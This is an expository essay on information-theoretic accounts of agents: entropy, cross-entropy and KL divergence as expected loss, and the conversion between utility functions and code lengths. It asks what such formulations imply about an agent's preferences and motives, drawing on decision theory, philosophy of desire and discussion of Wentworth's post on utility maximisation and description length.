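# Entropy and Expected Loss as Formulations of Agent Preference, and What They Imply About Motivation

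## Entropy, loss, preference and motive

Claude Shannon introduced the mathematics of information theory in 1948 to study communication. Its basic quantities measure how surprising an outcome is under a given set of probabilities, and how much surprise to expect on average. Researchers in statistics, neuroscience, economics and machine learning have since used these quantities to describe agents. In some accounts, an agent acts to make its observations predictable. In others, it seeks informative observations or adjusts its forecasts to minimize its expected loss.

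Many things minimise a quantity without wanting anything. A mathematical account of an agent as minimising entropy or expected loss therefore doesn't establish the psychological claim that the agent wants that quantity to be low, although it is easy to read it that way. Whether the agent does want this depends partly on what the quantity is and partly on what a want is.

### Loss, surprise and entropy

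A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. A loss function is a utility function with the sign reversed, so the agent prefers outcomes with lower numbers. *We Are Less Wrong than E. T. Jaynes on Loss Functions* points out that the choice between them is a matter of convention, as long as everyone knows which one is in use.

Suppose a person must choose an act a before learning which outcome x will occur, and x has probability p(x). The expected loss of the act is the loss under each outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability:

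L(P, a) = Σ p(x) L(x, a)

When the act is a forecast, the forecaster announces a distribution Q, which gives probability q(x) to each outcome x, and then one outcome happens. The surprise of outcome x is −log q(x), measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. An outcome given probability 1/2 has one bit of surprise, an outcome given 1/8 has three, and an outcome given probability 1 has none. Log loss is this surprise, treated as a penalty on the forecaster.

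If outcomes follow P while the forecaster announces Q, the expected log loss is the cross-entropy of P and Q:

CE(P, Q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

A forecaster who announces P itself pays, on average, the entropy of P:

H(P) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

The difference between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures the price of announcing the wrong distribution:

KL(P, Q) = CE(P, Q) − H(P) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

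KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log(q/p) under P cannot exceed the logarithm of the average of q/p. The average of q/p is at most 1, since the p's cancel and leave a sum of q's, so its logarithm is at most zero. KL divergence is minus the average of log(q/p), so it is at least zero. Entropy is therefore the lowest expected log loss that any forecaster of P can reach.

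For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time and a forecaster announces 90%, heads carries 0.152 bits of surprise and tails carries 3.322, so the average is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per toss. This is the lowest average any forecast of this coin can achieve. A forecast of 50% averages 1 bit, and a forecast of 99% averages 0.677 bits because the rare tails carry much more surprise. The amount by which each of these two averages exceeds 0.469 is the KL divergence for that forecast.

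### An entropy for every loss

Log loss is only one possible penalty. DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, considered an experimenter whose uncertainty about some unknown quantity has to be measured by a single number, and observed that the right number would typically depend on what the experimenter means to do with the knowledge. Where the available actions and their losses are known, the loss function presumably fixes the measure of uncertainty. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give the general definition. The generalised entropy of P, for a given loss function, is the least expected loss over all the acts available:

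H(P) = min over a of L(P, a)

Strictly, the formula takes an infimum, to cover cases where no act attains the minimum. With log loss it gives Shannon's entropy, and with another loss it gives another entropy, as the same coin example shows.

| Penalty | Best act for the 90% coin | Least expected loss, 90% coin | Least expected loss, fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | announce 90% heads | 0.469 bits | 1 bit |
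| Squared error, heads = 1 and tails = 0 | name the number 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Right or wrong, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess | guess heads | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The squared-error figure is the variance of the toss, and the right-or-wrong figure is the probability of the outcome the guesser did not name. Even a small change in the penalty changes the result. For example, the Brier score, which adds the squared errors for both outcomes, gives 0.18 where squared error gives 0.09.

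Under all three penalties, the fair coin is more uncertain than the biased one, though the amounts differ. With more than two outcomes, the ranking can also depend on the penalty. For example, one number might be either 0 or 100 with equal probability, and another might be 49, 50 or 51 with equal probability. The second number is more uncertain under log loss (1.585 bits against 1), but the first is far more uncertain under squared error (a variance of 2,500 against two thirds). An agent that "prefers less uncertainty" would therefore choose the first number under log loss and the second under squared error.

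The amount of information also depends on the loss function. DeGroot defined the information in an experiment as the expected reduction in uncertainty. Suppose a clue about the next coin toss will move a forecaster's probability of heads from 90% to either 80% or 100%, with equal chances. The clue provides 0.108 bits of information under log loss, 0.01 under squared error, and none under right-or-wrong loss, because the best guess is heads either way.

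*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) applies this to machine learning, where researchers have proposed many competing uncertainty measures. It concludes that two decision-makers facing different decisions need not use the same measure, and that neither choice is arbitrary. Conversely, Grünwald and Dawid show that, under some regularity conditions, any concave function of a probability distribution is the generalised entropy of some decision problem. Anyone who claims that an agent reduces uncertainty has therefore said little about the agent's goal unless they also say which decision the uncertainty bears on.

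### Two ways to lower the loss

Expected log loss is entropy plus KL divergence, and a forecaster might reduce either part. It can reduce the KL divergence by moving its forecast Q towards the true distribution P, which is ordinary learning. If the forecaster who announced 50% collects some data and then announces 90%, its expected loss falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, with the coin unchanged. It can also reduce the entropy by changing P. If it swaps the coin for one that lands heads 99% of the time, and announces 99%, its expected loss falls to 0.081 bits. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that an analogous split holds for other losses, with a "discrepancy" in place of KL divergence and the "dispersion" of the data in place of entropy.

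Changing the world can lower a forecaster's expected loss even if its forecast never changes. If the forecast stays at 90% heads, replacing a coin that lands heads 90% of the time with one that always lands heads reduces the expected loss from 0.469 bits to 0.152. In general, when Q is fixed, expected log loss is lowest in a world that always produces the most probable outcome under Q. In this case log q(x) acts as a utility function, and a theorem establishes the equivalence.

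The standard mathematics of forecasting assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the outcome. Grünwald and Dawid describe a game between a decision-maker and "Nature", which settles the outcome, and they suppose that the outcome does not depend on the act chosen. This assumption is sensible for someone betting on a coin across the room, and it makes entropy the lowest expected loss a forecaster can achieve. A forecaster who can influence how the coin lands can lower that minimum.

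Predictive theories of the brain include both routes. In predictive processing, the brain continually predicts its sensory input and works to keep its prediction errors small. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, describe how these errors either update the brain's model or lead the agent to change the input by acting on the world. Some predictive processing theorists call this combined process active inference.

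Lowering loss looks like a preference about the world only when the agent does it by changing the world. A meteorologist who improves her forecast of tomorrow's rain shows no liking for rain or sunshine. If she seeded the clouds to make tomorrow easier to predict, she would be showing a preference about the weather. But a forecast can also change events by accident. A published warning that a bank will fail can start the run that brings the bank down, which lowers the forecaster's loss even though nobody caused the failure for that purpose. The change is evidence of a preference only if it happened *because* it would lower the loss.

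Even then, the agent might not care about the coin or the weather itself. *We Are Less Wrong than E. T. Jaynes on Loss Functions* distinguishes goals about the agent's own state, such as hunger, from goals about the outside world, such as an imagined machine's goal of having as many paperclips as possible in the universe. An agent that swapped a coin purely to keep its own loss low would have the first kind of goal, so it would be equally happy with a coin that always landed tails.

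Expected loss also depends on whose probabilities are used to compute the average. The forecaster who wrongly announces 99% heads expects to lose 0.081 bits per toss, but its actual average loss is 0.677. It expects a lower loss than the accurate forecaster does, yet performs worse. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* stresses that a model's uncertainty, its actual predictive performance and the dispersion of the data are separate quantities, and that uncertainty alone is a poor guide to whether to trust the model. This matters for motive because a system that reduces "its entropy" may have learned something or made the world more regular, but it may also just have become overconfident.

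### Three readings of "the system minimises L"

A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the lowest point, and a physicist can describe its path as minimising potential energy. The physicist's description may be accurate and useful, but it does not imply that the marble has goals.

Economists have a version of this reading called revealed preference. If someone's choices satisfy certain axioms of consistency, then by a theorem of the statistician Leonard Savage an observer can represent those choices as maximising some expected utility. *Information Theory for Agents in Artificial Intelligence, Psychology, and Economics* quotes the economist Ken Binmore on what he calls the Causal Utility Fallacy, the mistake of thinking that the agent chose b over a because b had the higher utility. In the theory of revealed preference, the observer assigns b the higher utility because the agent chose it. The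 paper concludes that "the agent only behaves as though a utility exists".

Some economists have stopped there and left psychology alone. The same paper reproduces an argument by the philosopher Daniel Hausman that shows why this is a mistake. A good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably, but a test drive is not the only way to judge one. Looking under the hood also helps, because the state of the engine is evidence of how the car will run next winter. A summary of past behaviour, whether of a car or of an agent, may fail in circumstances unlike those that produced it, so it matters there whether the loss function corresponds to anything inside the agent.

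In machine learning, L is usually a training objective. Engineers choose a loss and run a procedure that adjusts the system's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to lower that loss on a set of examples. The procedure actually computes L and uses it at every step, so the minimising is more than an observer's description. But the finished system may contain nothing that represents L. For example, suppose a program's only parameter is a probability of heads, and engineers fit it to ten thousand tosses of the biased coin by minimising log loss. The result is a stored number close to 0.9. Log loss explains why the number is close to 0.9 and not 0.6, but it would be strange to attribute a motive to the number. A larger system might well come to represent its loss and act on that representation, but that would need separate evidence.

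The third possibility is that low L is a motive of the system, meaning that some state of the system itself disposes it to bring low L about. Philosophers have discussed this kind of definition at length in their work on desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes the most widely held theory as one that identifies a desire with a disposition to act. In the theory's simplest form, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This counts too many dispositions as desires, since a woman with a stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter but does not desire to stutter. The usual revision is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one *believes* are likely to bring it about. Someone who wants a mango will try the fridge, then the shop, then a friend, and the desire is what these efforts have in common.

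This repair makes the question about loss partly testable. A system with a motive for low log loss should use whatever means it believes will work. Suppose a forecasting system can swap the coin and understands the effect of a swap. If it keeps adjusting its forecast instead, that is evidence against the motive, though not conclusive, because the system might have a stronger desire to leave the coin alone. The bare program with its stored 0.9 can be ruled out without this test, because it has no beliefs about what would lower its loss.

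The action-based theory has critics even in its repaired form. The philosopher Dennis Stampe described a nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will produce a double fault, and who becomes disposed to serve that way because of this belief, even though she does not want to double fault. In reply, some theorists define a desire as a state whose function is to produce certain actions, whether or not it succeeds. On this definition, the player's belief is not a desire, because causing the fault it predicts is not part of its function.

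Another theory of desire, Timothy Schroeder's, connects training and motive much more closely. Drawing on research into the brain's dopamine system, he argues that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. On his view, a creature that used a representation of its own prediction loss as its learning signal might, for that reason alone, desire low loss. The coin program still would not qualify, because it represents no loss and the fitting procedure was outside it. One consequence of the theory, noted in the encyclopedia's entry, is that a creature that by its nature could neither move nor feel could still have desires, provided it could represent and learn in the right way. Many people will find that hard to accept, but anyone who does accept it has a reason to examine where a system's learning signal comes from and whether the signal belongs to the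 system.

### Belief, desire and direction of fit

Expected loss combines the probabilities p(x), which represent how likely the agent thinks each x is, with the losses L(x, a), which represent how bad each result would be. The formula allows any probabilities to be paired with any losses. Junker and colleagues quote the philosopher David Lewis making the same point: "Any values can go with any credences", where credences are degrees of belief.

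This division matches the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume. As Junker and colleagues state it, explaining purposeful action requires both beliefs and desires, desires do not reduce to beliefs, and only desires have motivational force. The belief that there is water in the kitchen motivates someone only if they want water or something that water would help with. "Desire" here includes approval and considered judgements of value as well as cravings.

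Philosophers often explain the difference between belief and desire through direction of fit. When a belief does not match the world, the belief ought to change. When a desire does not match the world, the agent has a motive to change the world. Suppose a distribution gives 90% to heads, but the coin lands heads 60% of the time. If the 90% is a belief, the agent should revise it to 60%. If it is a desire, the agent has a motive to change the coin. The penalty, −log q(x), is the same in both cases, and so is the amount by which it exceeds the minimum. The formula for log loss does not specify whether the distribution or the coin should change.

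Colin Klein, whose argument Junker and colleagues recount, thinks that learning poses a problem for the proposal that a prediction can play the role of a desire if the agent refuses to revise it. Suppose a thirsty person goes to the tap because she predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". She must hold this prediction stubbornly, or a long spell of thirst would count as evidence against it and she would revise it instead of getting up. But when she learns that the tap water is contaminated, she ought to stop acting on the prediction at once. It must therefore be too stubborn to yield to her thirst but still change when drinking the water is no longer worth doing. One could add conditions ("unless the water is contaminated, when I am thirsty…"), but the list would soon grow longer than any creature could plausibly store. A Humean can explain the case more simply by saying that her preferences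 among drinks change and her other beliefs stay the same.

Some philosophers dispute the Humean theory, holding that a judgement that something is good, or that one has a duty to do it, can lead to action without any prior desire. Others identify desire with a kind of belief. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* argues that to desire something is to believe that there is reason to act for it, and that this view is compatible with the difference in direction of fit. Lewis argued against a related idea, that a rational agent is motivated to make something true to the extent that she believes it good. He showed that this idea leads to inconsistency within a familiar form of decision theory, because rational belief and rational desire change differently in response to new evidence. Several philosophers have replied with reformulations that they think avoid the inconsistency.

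Much of this can stay open here. Junker and colleagues point out that someone who rejects separate desires may still accept two directions of fit, in which either a mind changes to fit the world or the world changes to fit a mind. That distinction is enough to make it meaningful to ask which role a probability distribution plays in a given system.

### Two senses of "intrinsic"

The word "intrinsic" also causes confusion because engineers and philosophers use it differently. In philosophy, an agent has an intrinsic motive when it wants something for its own sake, and an instrumental motive when it wants something as a means to something else, as most people want money. The distinction depends on how a want relates to the agent's other wants.

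Kiefer (2025) explains in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that psychologists use "intrinsic motivation" for the tendency of intelligent creatures to explore, learn and grow without specific external rewards. Machine learning adopted the phrase as an operational term for methods that select actions based on structural features of the agent and its interaction with the environment, rather than on a reward designed for one particular task. An intrinsic reward is one that the system computes from its own predictions or range of options, such as the size of its latest prediction error. A point for reaching the exit of a maze would be an extrinsic reward.

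The two distinctions are independent. An engineer may add a bonus for prediction error only because robots that explore tend to find the exit sooner. The reward is then intrinsic, but the engineer's reason for including it is instrumental. The reward formula does not settle whether the trained robot wants novelty for its own sake, wants it as a means to the exit, or has learned some habits of movement and wants nothing. Conversely, a system trained only on points from outside might end up wanting the points, or the exits, for their own sake, which would be an intrinsic motive produced by an extrinsic reward.

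Even among engineers, the line between intrinsic motivation and hand-written reward is not sharp. Active inference agents have a distribution over the observations they "prefer", and Kiefer allows that it can count as intrinsic motivation because it is built into the agent rather than learned. He adds that in working models it functions much like a hand-written reward.

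## Any utility function can be written as a code length

For a fixed forecast, log loss ranks possible worlds, so it behaves like a utility function. Conversely, any utility function over a finite set of outcomes is the logarithm of some probability distribution, up to the choice of zero and unit. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore also minimises the expected length of a message describing the world, provided the message uses the code matched to that distribution.

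The mathematics is short and undisputed in the finite case, but people disagree about what it implies about the agent. That depends a good deal on whether the argument starts from probabilities or from utilities.

### Reward as the logarithm of a probability

Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, start from probabilities. They consider a system that has no explicit reward signal and is more likely to produce some histories than others. An observer might explain this by supposing that the likelier histories are more desirable to the system. Ortega and Braun ask what form a numerical reward would have to take if that were so.

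They impose three conditions. The reward of an event must be a real number. Rewards must also add up along a sequence, so that the reward of x and y together is the reward of x plus the reward of y given x:

r(x, y) = r(x) + r(y | x)

Their example is drinking coffee and eating a croissant. The condition does not make two coffees worth twice as much as one, because the second coffee counts for whatever it is worth to someone who has just had the first. Finally, one event must have a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher probability. Only one kind of function satisfies all of this:

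r(x) = k log Pr(x), with k > 0

Because reward must rank events as probability does, it must be an increasing function g of probability alone. If n events occur in a row, each with probability p given the ones before, their joint probability is pⁿ and, by additivity, their total reward is n g(p), so g(pⁿ) = n g(p). The logarithm has this property. To show that only its multiples do, the proof compares p with another probability q and shows that g(p)/g(q) and log p/log q both lie between the same two fractions, which can be made arbitrarily close. The two ratios must therefore be equal.

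The constant k only sets the unit. Reward is minus surprise, and the expected reward of a random process is minus its entropy.

This apparent derivation of an entropy-minimising motive depends on the condition that ties reward to probability, since the other two conditions don't relate them. In a later paper, *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, Ortega and Braun (2010) describe it as a "teleological" interpretation, in which A is more probable than B because A is more desirable. That explanation is sometimes right. A thirsty dog will probably end up at its water bowl because it wants water. But a man with a tremor will probably spill his tea even though he doesn't want to.

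The problem is worse when the probabilities include beliefs. In the 2009 model, an agent is a probability distribution over both its own actions and the observations it expects. Ortega and Braun give the example of an agent watching a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. After seeing n heads in t tosses, the agent gives heads a probability of (n + 1)/(t + 2). As it learns, the KL divergence between the coin's distribution and the agent's predictions falls towards zero, and the agent's expected reward rises towards its maximum of −0.469 bits per toss, the negative of the coin's entropy. The agent has only become better at forecasting, but by the condition on probability it now also finds heads more desirable than tails. Someone who had bet on tails could learn the same probabilities and still want tails.

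The other example is matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. In the simulation, both players drift towards random play, which is the standard solution of the game. If both instead always showed heads and each expected the other to do so, every entropy and KL divergence in the reward formula would be zero. Both players would then receive the highest reward the theory allows, even though one of them would lose every round.

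A defender can reply that the theory infers preferences from behaviour, and that a player who always shows heads has revealed no wish to win. This reply is consistent, but "desirable" then means little more than "probable", and explaining the history by its desirability would be Binmore's Causal Utility Fallacy.

### From a utility to a code

A second theorem in the same paper starts from the desirabilities and constructs a probability distribution to match them. This doesn't require likely events to be desirable, because the constructed distribution need not describe what will happen. John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) builds a general account of optimisation on the same conversion.

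A code assigns a string to each outcome, and an efficient code gives short strings to common outcomes. Morse code, for example, uses one symbol for "e" and four for "q". The best code for a distribution P uses −log p(x) bits for outcome x, which is the surprise of x under P. This length is often not a whole number, but encoding many outcomes together makes the rounding error per outcome negligible. If a distribution makes a house on a building site probable, its best code gives short descriptions to worlds with a house and long ones to worlds with piles of lumber, so the builders shorten the description of the world by building the house.

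Let W be the distribution over states of the world that results from some act, and let P be the preference distribution that supplies the code. The expected code length is then the cross-entropy CE(W, P), with P in the place of the forecast. To obtain P from a utility function u, choose any positive number α and set

p(x) = exp(α u(x)) / Σ exp(α u(y))

Taking logarithms gives log p(x) = α u(x) minus a constant. The constant is the same for every state, so the expected code length is that constant minus α times the expected utility, and the act that maximises expected utility also minimises expected code length. This is enough to represent the agent's preferences, because adding a constant to its utilities or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change its choices. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's active inference framework constructs preference distributions in the same way,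 as Wentworth suspected when he wrote the post.

A complex world can have a short code. The commenter Sonata Green asked about a person who wants a wall with as many cubbyholes for pigeons as possible. There are more ways to arrange many holes than few, so the wall this person wants seems to need a longer description. Wentworth answered that one should use a code that gives smooth walls even longer descriptions.

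For example, consider three states with utilities 2, 1 and 0. If α is chosen so that each state's weight is 2 raised to the power of its utility, the weights are 4, 2 and 1, and the probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The code lengths are then 0.807, 1.807 and 2.807 bits, so each extra unit of utility shortens the code by exactly one bit.

Wentworth next splits the cross-entropy into the entropy H(W) and the divergence KL(W, P). He interprets them as two parts of the agent's objective, one to make the world more predictable and the other to make its distribution resemble P. The table gives both terms for four worlds an agent might bring about.

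| World | Expected utility | Entropy | KL from P | Expected code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always the best state | 2 | 0 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| the states in P's proportions | 1.429 | 1.379 | 0 | 1.379 |
| each state a third of the time | 1 | 1.585 | 0.222 | 1.807 |
| always the middle state | 1 | 0 | 1.807 | 1.807 |

The last column ranks the worlds exactly as expected utility does, but neither of the two columns that add up to it does. An anonymous commenter observed that an agent with full control would put all its probability on the best state, where entropy is zero, so the agent never has to trade one term off against the other. Wentworth agreed, but added that the KL term still determines which state the agent chooses. The table shows this, since always having the best state and always having the middle state both have zero entropy, and the one-bit difference between their totals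 comes entirely from the KL divergence.

A utility maximiser has a single want, even when its objective is written as a sum of two terms. A shopper who looks for the lowest total price is minimising the price before tax plus the tax, but she has no separate aversion to tax and will pay more of it if the total is lower. Similarly, the agent in the table is indifferent between the two worlds with an expected utility of 1, although one is perfectly predictable and the other is as unpredictable as a world with three states can be.

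### Matching a distribution is a different aim

An agent that took "make the world look like P" literally and minimised only KL divergence would prefer a world where the worst state occurs with probability 1/7 to one where the best state is certain. It would even prefer a uniform random draw from the three states, with a divergence of 0.222 bits, to the certainty of the best state, with a divergence of 0.807 bits.

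The two agents also respond differently to a change of units. If the utilities are 20, 10 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0, the expected-utility maximiser behaves as before, but the matching agent now aims for the best state 99.9% of the time. With utilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the matching agent aims for proportions of about 36%, 33% and 31%, which is close to indifference. These distributions all describe the same utility maximiser equally well, but they differ in how often the worst state should occur. The utility function therefore doesn't determine a single world that the agent wants. Wentworth himself notes that every positive α gives a model that leaves the behaviour unchanged.

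The matching agent minimises KL(W, P), which is the same as maximising expected utility plus 1/α times the entropy of W. In the example, the best state scores 2 + 0 = 2, while the world in P's proportions scores 1.429 + 1.379 = 2.807. Removing the entropy term from a utility maximiser's objective and keeping only the KL term therefore produces an agent with a bonus for randomness.

Such agents are common in engineering. Ortega and Braun call expected utility plus weighted entropy the "free utility", and generalise it to a decision-maker with some initial distribution W₀ over what it will do. It then maximises

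Σ w(x) u(x) − τ KL(W, W₀)

where τ, the temperature, sets the price of departing from W₀. The solution multiplies each initial probability by exp(u(x)/τ) and rescales so that the total is 1. When τ is close to zero the agent picks the best option outright, and when τ is very large it stays with its initial habits. In KL control, W₀ is the way a system would move if left alone, an idea that Ortega and Braun, in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, trace to earlier work by Emanuel Todorov. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning gives a bonus for entropy in the agent's choice of actions. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, adapt a related framework to measure how goal-directed a system is. In all of these methods the temperature is a real setting, and doubling every reward while leaving it alone changes what the agent does.

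An agent's objective can include an entropy term even if the agent doesn't like randomness. Ortega and Braun use theirs to account for limited resources. Finding the best action takes computation, and the KL divergence represents the effort of moving away from a starting policy. An engineer might include the same term so that a robot keeps trying different actions while it learns. The formula might also fit a diner who orders something new each week because she wants variety, and only in her case would the term describe something wanted for its own sake.

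Expected utility is also compatible with a preference for lower entropy. Allahverdyan, Galstyan and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Decision Making via Entropy Minimization*, study an agent that gives up a fixed amount of expected utility to explore and must then choose the probability of each action. With three or more actions, the mixture with the least entropy keeps a noticeable probability on the action with the lowest utility, whereas an agent that maximises entropy for the same sacrifice ignores that action. The two agents have the same utilities and the same expected utility, so the difference between their choices reflects an additional preference.

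The order of the distributions in the formula also matters. Suppose there are two states, with utilities of 0.001 and 0. Action A produces the better state 99% of the time and action B produces it 50% of the time. Expected utility slightly favours A. The preference distribution P is almost even, and CE(W, P) is 0.9993 bits for A and 1.0000 for B, so it also favours A. With the distributions reversed, CE(P, W) is 3.33 bits for A and 1 bit for B, which strongly favours B. The reversed formula measures how badly a forecaster who expected the results of A would do if outcomes followed P instead. It penalises any action that makes a state with substantial probability under P very unlikely, however little the agent would miss that state. Leon Lang, who reviewed Wentworth's post, thought that its KL term had the two distributions the wrong way round, but the surrounding algebra in the post gives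 the order used here.

### Holding the entropy fixed

Wentworth was most interested in cases where the agent cannot reduce entropy, as in thermodynamics. With H(W) fixed, only the KL term can vary, so "make the world look like P" accurately describes what a utility maximiser does. He also claims that one can always make the entropy fixed by adding variables to the description of the world. Lang wrote that he did not fully understand why this works.

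Wentworth's own example is an agent that can set a number by either flipping a coin or rolling a die. Suppose the coin is fair and shows 1 or 2, and the agent gets a utility of 1 if the number is 1 or 2 and 0 otherwise. Using powers of 2 again, P gives probability 1/4 to each of the numbers 1 and 2, and 1/8 to each of the other four. The coin is flipped and the die is rolled every time, and both results are recorded along with the number, which copies whichever one the agent chose. The entropy of the full record is then log₂ 12 = 3.585 bits in either case. The enlarged preference distribution gives every combination of coin and die results the same probability, and makes the number independent of both.

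| Choice | Expected utility | Code length for the number | KL for the number alone | KL for the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coin | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| die | 0.333 | 2.667 | 0.082 | 2.667 |

An agent that minimised the KL divergence of the number alone would roll the die, even though the coin is better by its own utilities. Minimising the KL divergence of the full record makes it flip the coin instead. The construction works because the KL divergence of the full record exactly equals the old code length, as the last column shows. The added variables raise the cross-entropy by 3.585 bits, and subtracting the fixed entropy, which is also 3.585 bits, cancels that increase.

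However, the target is now rather strange. In the enlarged preference distribution, the number is independent of the coin and the die, but in every world the agent can produce, the number is a copy of one of them. The KL divergence therefore never falls below 2 bits. The agent makes the world as similar as it can to a distribution that the world cannot match, and an observer who wanted to know the agent's goal would learn more from the utilities than from that distribution.

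### Counting bits of optimisation

Wentworth offered his formula to make precise the intuition that optimisation squeezes the world into a small set of states, and he named two predecessors. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) takes the fraction of possible outcomes, under some measure, that the agent ranks at least as high as the one achieved. He scores the outcome as minus the base-2 logarithm of that fraction. The second best of eight equally weighted outcomes scores 2 bits, because a quarter of the outcomes are at least that good.

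*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system without reference to an agent, as one that tends to evolve from a broad range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it along the way. A team building a house qualifies because the builders will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. So does a program that finds the square root of two by successive improvement, because overwriting its current estimate mid-run only delays the answer. A ball in a valley qualifies even without an agent. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system robust to more kinds of disturbance, such as a barrier halfway down.

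These accounts give different answers even for the three states. If all three are equally likely by default, reaching the best one counts as 1.585 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, whether its utility is 2 or 2,000, because only the order matters. On Wentworth's measure, going from the worst state to the best saves 2 bits, and it would save 2,000 if the best state's utility were 2,000. The post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) grants that the equivalence is as strong as it could be, but argues that, in general, the extra "bits" an action achieves are just extra units of expected utility, so their number depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Optimisation still has no exact definition, and *Defining optimization*, an undated page by a research group, lists finding one among the group's core problems.

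The commenter localdeity raised a related objection, using an agent that is easy to please. The world has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and the agent dislikes a random quarter of them and likes the rest equally. Picking out one of the states it likes takes 99.58 bits, so satisfying the agent "compresses" the world from 100 bits to 99.58. It seems odd to call this description-length minimisation when the description barely gets shorter. Wentworth replied that the small reduction is informative, because the agent has a huge target, needs little optimisation to hit it, and can be given what it wants by other agents without their giving up much themselves. He added that utilities have no absolute size, while compression gives a meaningful measure of how large a change is.

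The reply is a persuasive defence of counting states, which is what Yudkowsky does, but not of the code length that comes from utilities. If liked states have a utility of 1 and disliked ones 0, then moving from a random state to a liked one raises expected utility by a quarter. With powers of 2, this saves a quarter of a bit, or 25 bits if one first multiplies the utilities by 100. The figure of 0.42 bits comes from the number of liked states and does not depend on the utilities.

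localdeity also doubted that compression tracks effort. Imagine a wall with ten rows of ten cubbyholes and ten heavy rocks. Filling the top row narrows down the possible arrangements exactly as much as filling the bottom row, but it takes more work. Typing 100 chosen digits selects one possibility out of 10¹⁰⁰, or 332 bits, while making one's fortune exactly a trillion dollars selects one out of about 10¹², or 40 bits, and the typing is a good deal easier. Wentworth answered that energy matters because it is limited and has other uses. If the description includes the rest of the world, then energy spent on the top row is energy no longer available for shortening descriptions elsewhere, and the cost shows up there.

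This resolves the rocks example, but localdeity gave another. The energy that turns one enormous stone die to a chosen face could instead turn a thousand smaller dice. One six-sided die accounts for 2.585 bits, and a thousand account for 2,585. Including the whole world does not remove the discrepancy, because both jobs use up the same amount of energy. This suggests that code length measures how specific a result is under a chosen distribution, and that difficulty is a separate matter that depends on the means available.

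### Utilities with no upper limit

Daniel Kokotajlo, a commenter, asked how the equivalence could hold for an agent that always wants more paperclips. Its utility has no maximum, but a code length cannot fall below zero, so a best state ought to exist. Rohin Shah replied that a world with room for more paperclips is bigger and takes more bits to describe before anyone has optimised it, so its description can shrink further.

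Wentworth's own reply identifies the technical problem. If the weights exp(α u(x)) add up to infinity, no rescaling can turn them into probabilities that add up to 1. Very negative utilities are harmless because they give probabilities close to zero, but the problem can occur even when the utilities have an upper limit. For example, if every whole number of paperclips has a utility of 1, the weights are all equal and there are infinitely many of them. The conversion theorem in Ortega and Braun covers countable sets of outcomes and requires only that desirability have an upper bound, so it needs an extra condition when the set is infinite.

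The remedy is to cap the number of paperclips and then raise the cap. Suppose each clip adds one unit of utility and a world's probability is proportional to 2 raised to its utility. With a cap of 100, a world with 90 clips has a code length of about 10 bits and one with 91 has a code length of about 9. With a cap of 1,000, the code lengths are about 910 and 909. Both grow without limit as the cap rises, but they still differ by one bit, and such differences are enough to guide every choice. Bayesian statisticians similarly use "improper" distributions, which have no finite total.

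Dropping the cap preserves the ranking but loses most of the interpretation. Only differences in code length remain, and these are the utility function in other units. There is no longer a distribution to sample a world from, so there is no world for the agent to imitate.

### Whose model is it?

Another commenter, Jeffrey Ladish, wondered whether intelligent agents with different goals would converge on a shared model of the world. Wentworth's reply included a correction that matters for motive: neither distribution in his formula has to be the optimiser's own model. W is an observer's account of what will happen, and P specifies what the world is being optimised towards. There doesn't have to be an optimiser, since his definition also covers a physical system that drifts over time towards states with short codes, such as a marble settling in a bowl.

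The theorem therefore implies nothing about what is inside the system. Wentworth suggests that for the system to contain an optimiser, some part of it has to select the settings that shorten the code, and probably has to do so across a range of environments. He conjectures that fixed responses limit how well such a part can do this, and that to do better it needs knowledge of its surroundings, and hence a model of its own. Thomas Kwa, commenting on the same post, wrote that this line of work was meant to prove that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably has an internal world-model and a search process. He noted that Wentworth had not proved this, and offered $5,000 for a proof. Such a theorem would connect a system's behaviour to its internal structure, which rewriting utilities as code lengths does not do.

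In 2008, Yudkowsky put a condition on attributing goals to a system. If a coin always comes up heads, we learn nothing more by saying that it wants to. Attributing goals is useful when it lets an observer predict where a system will end up without being able to predict the steps, and when no simpler description does as well. But this condition concerns what an observer is entitled to say, and he allows that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of humans as having goals.

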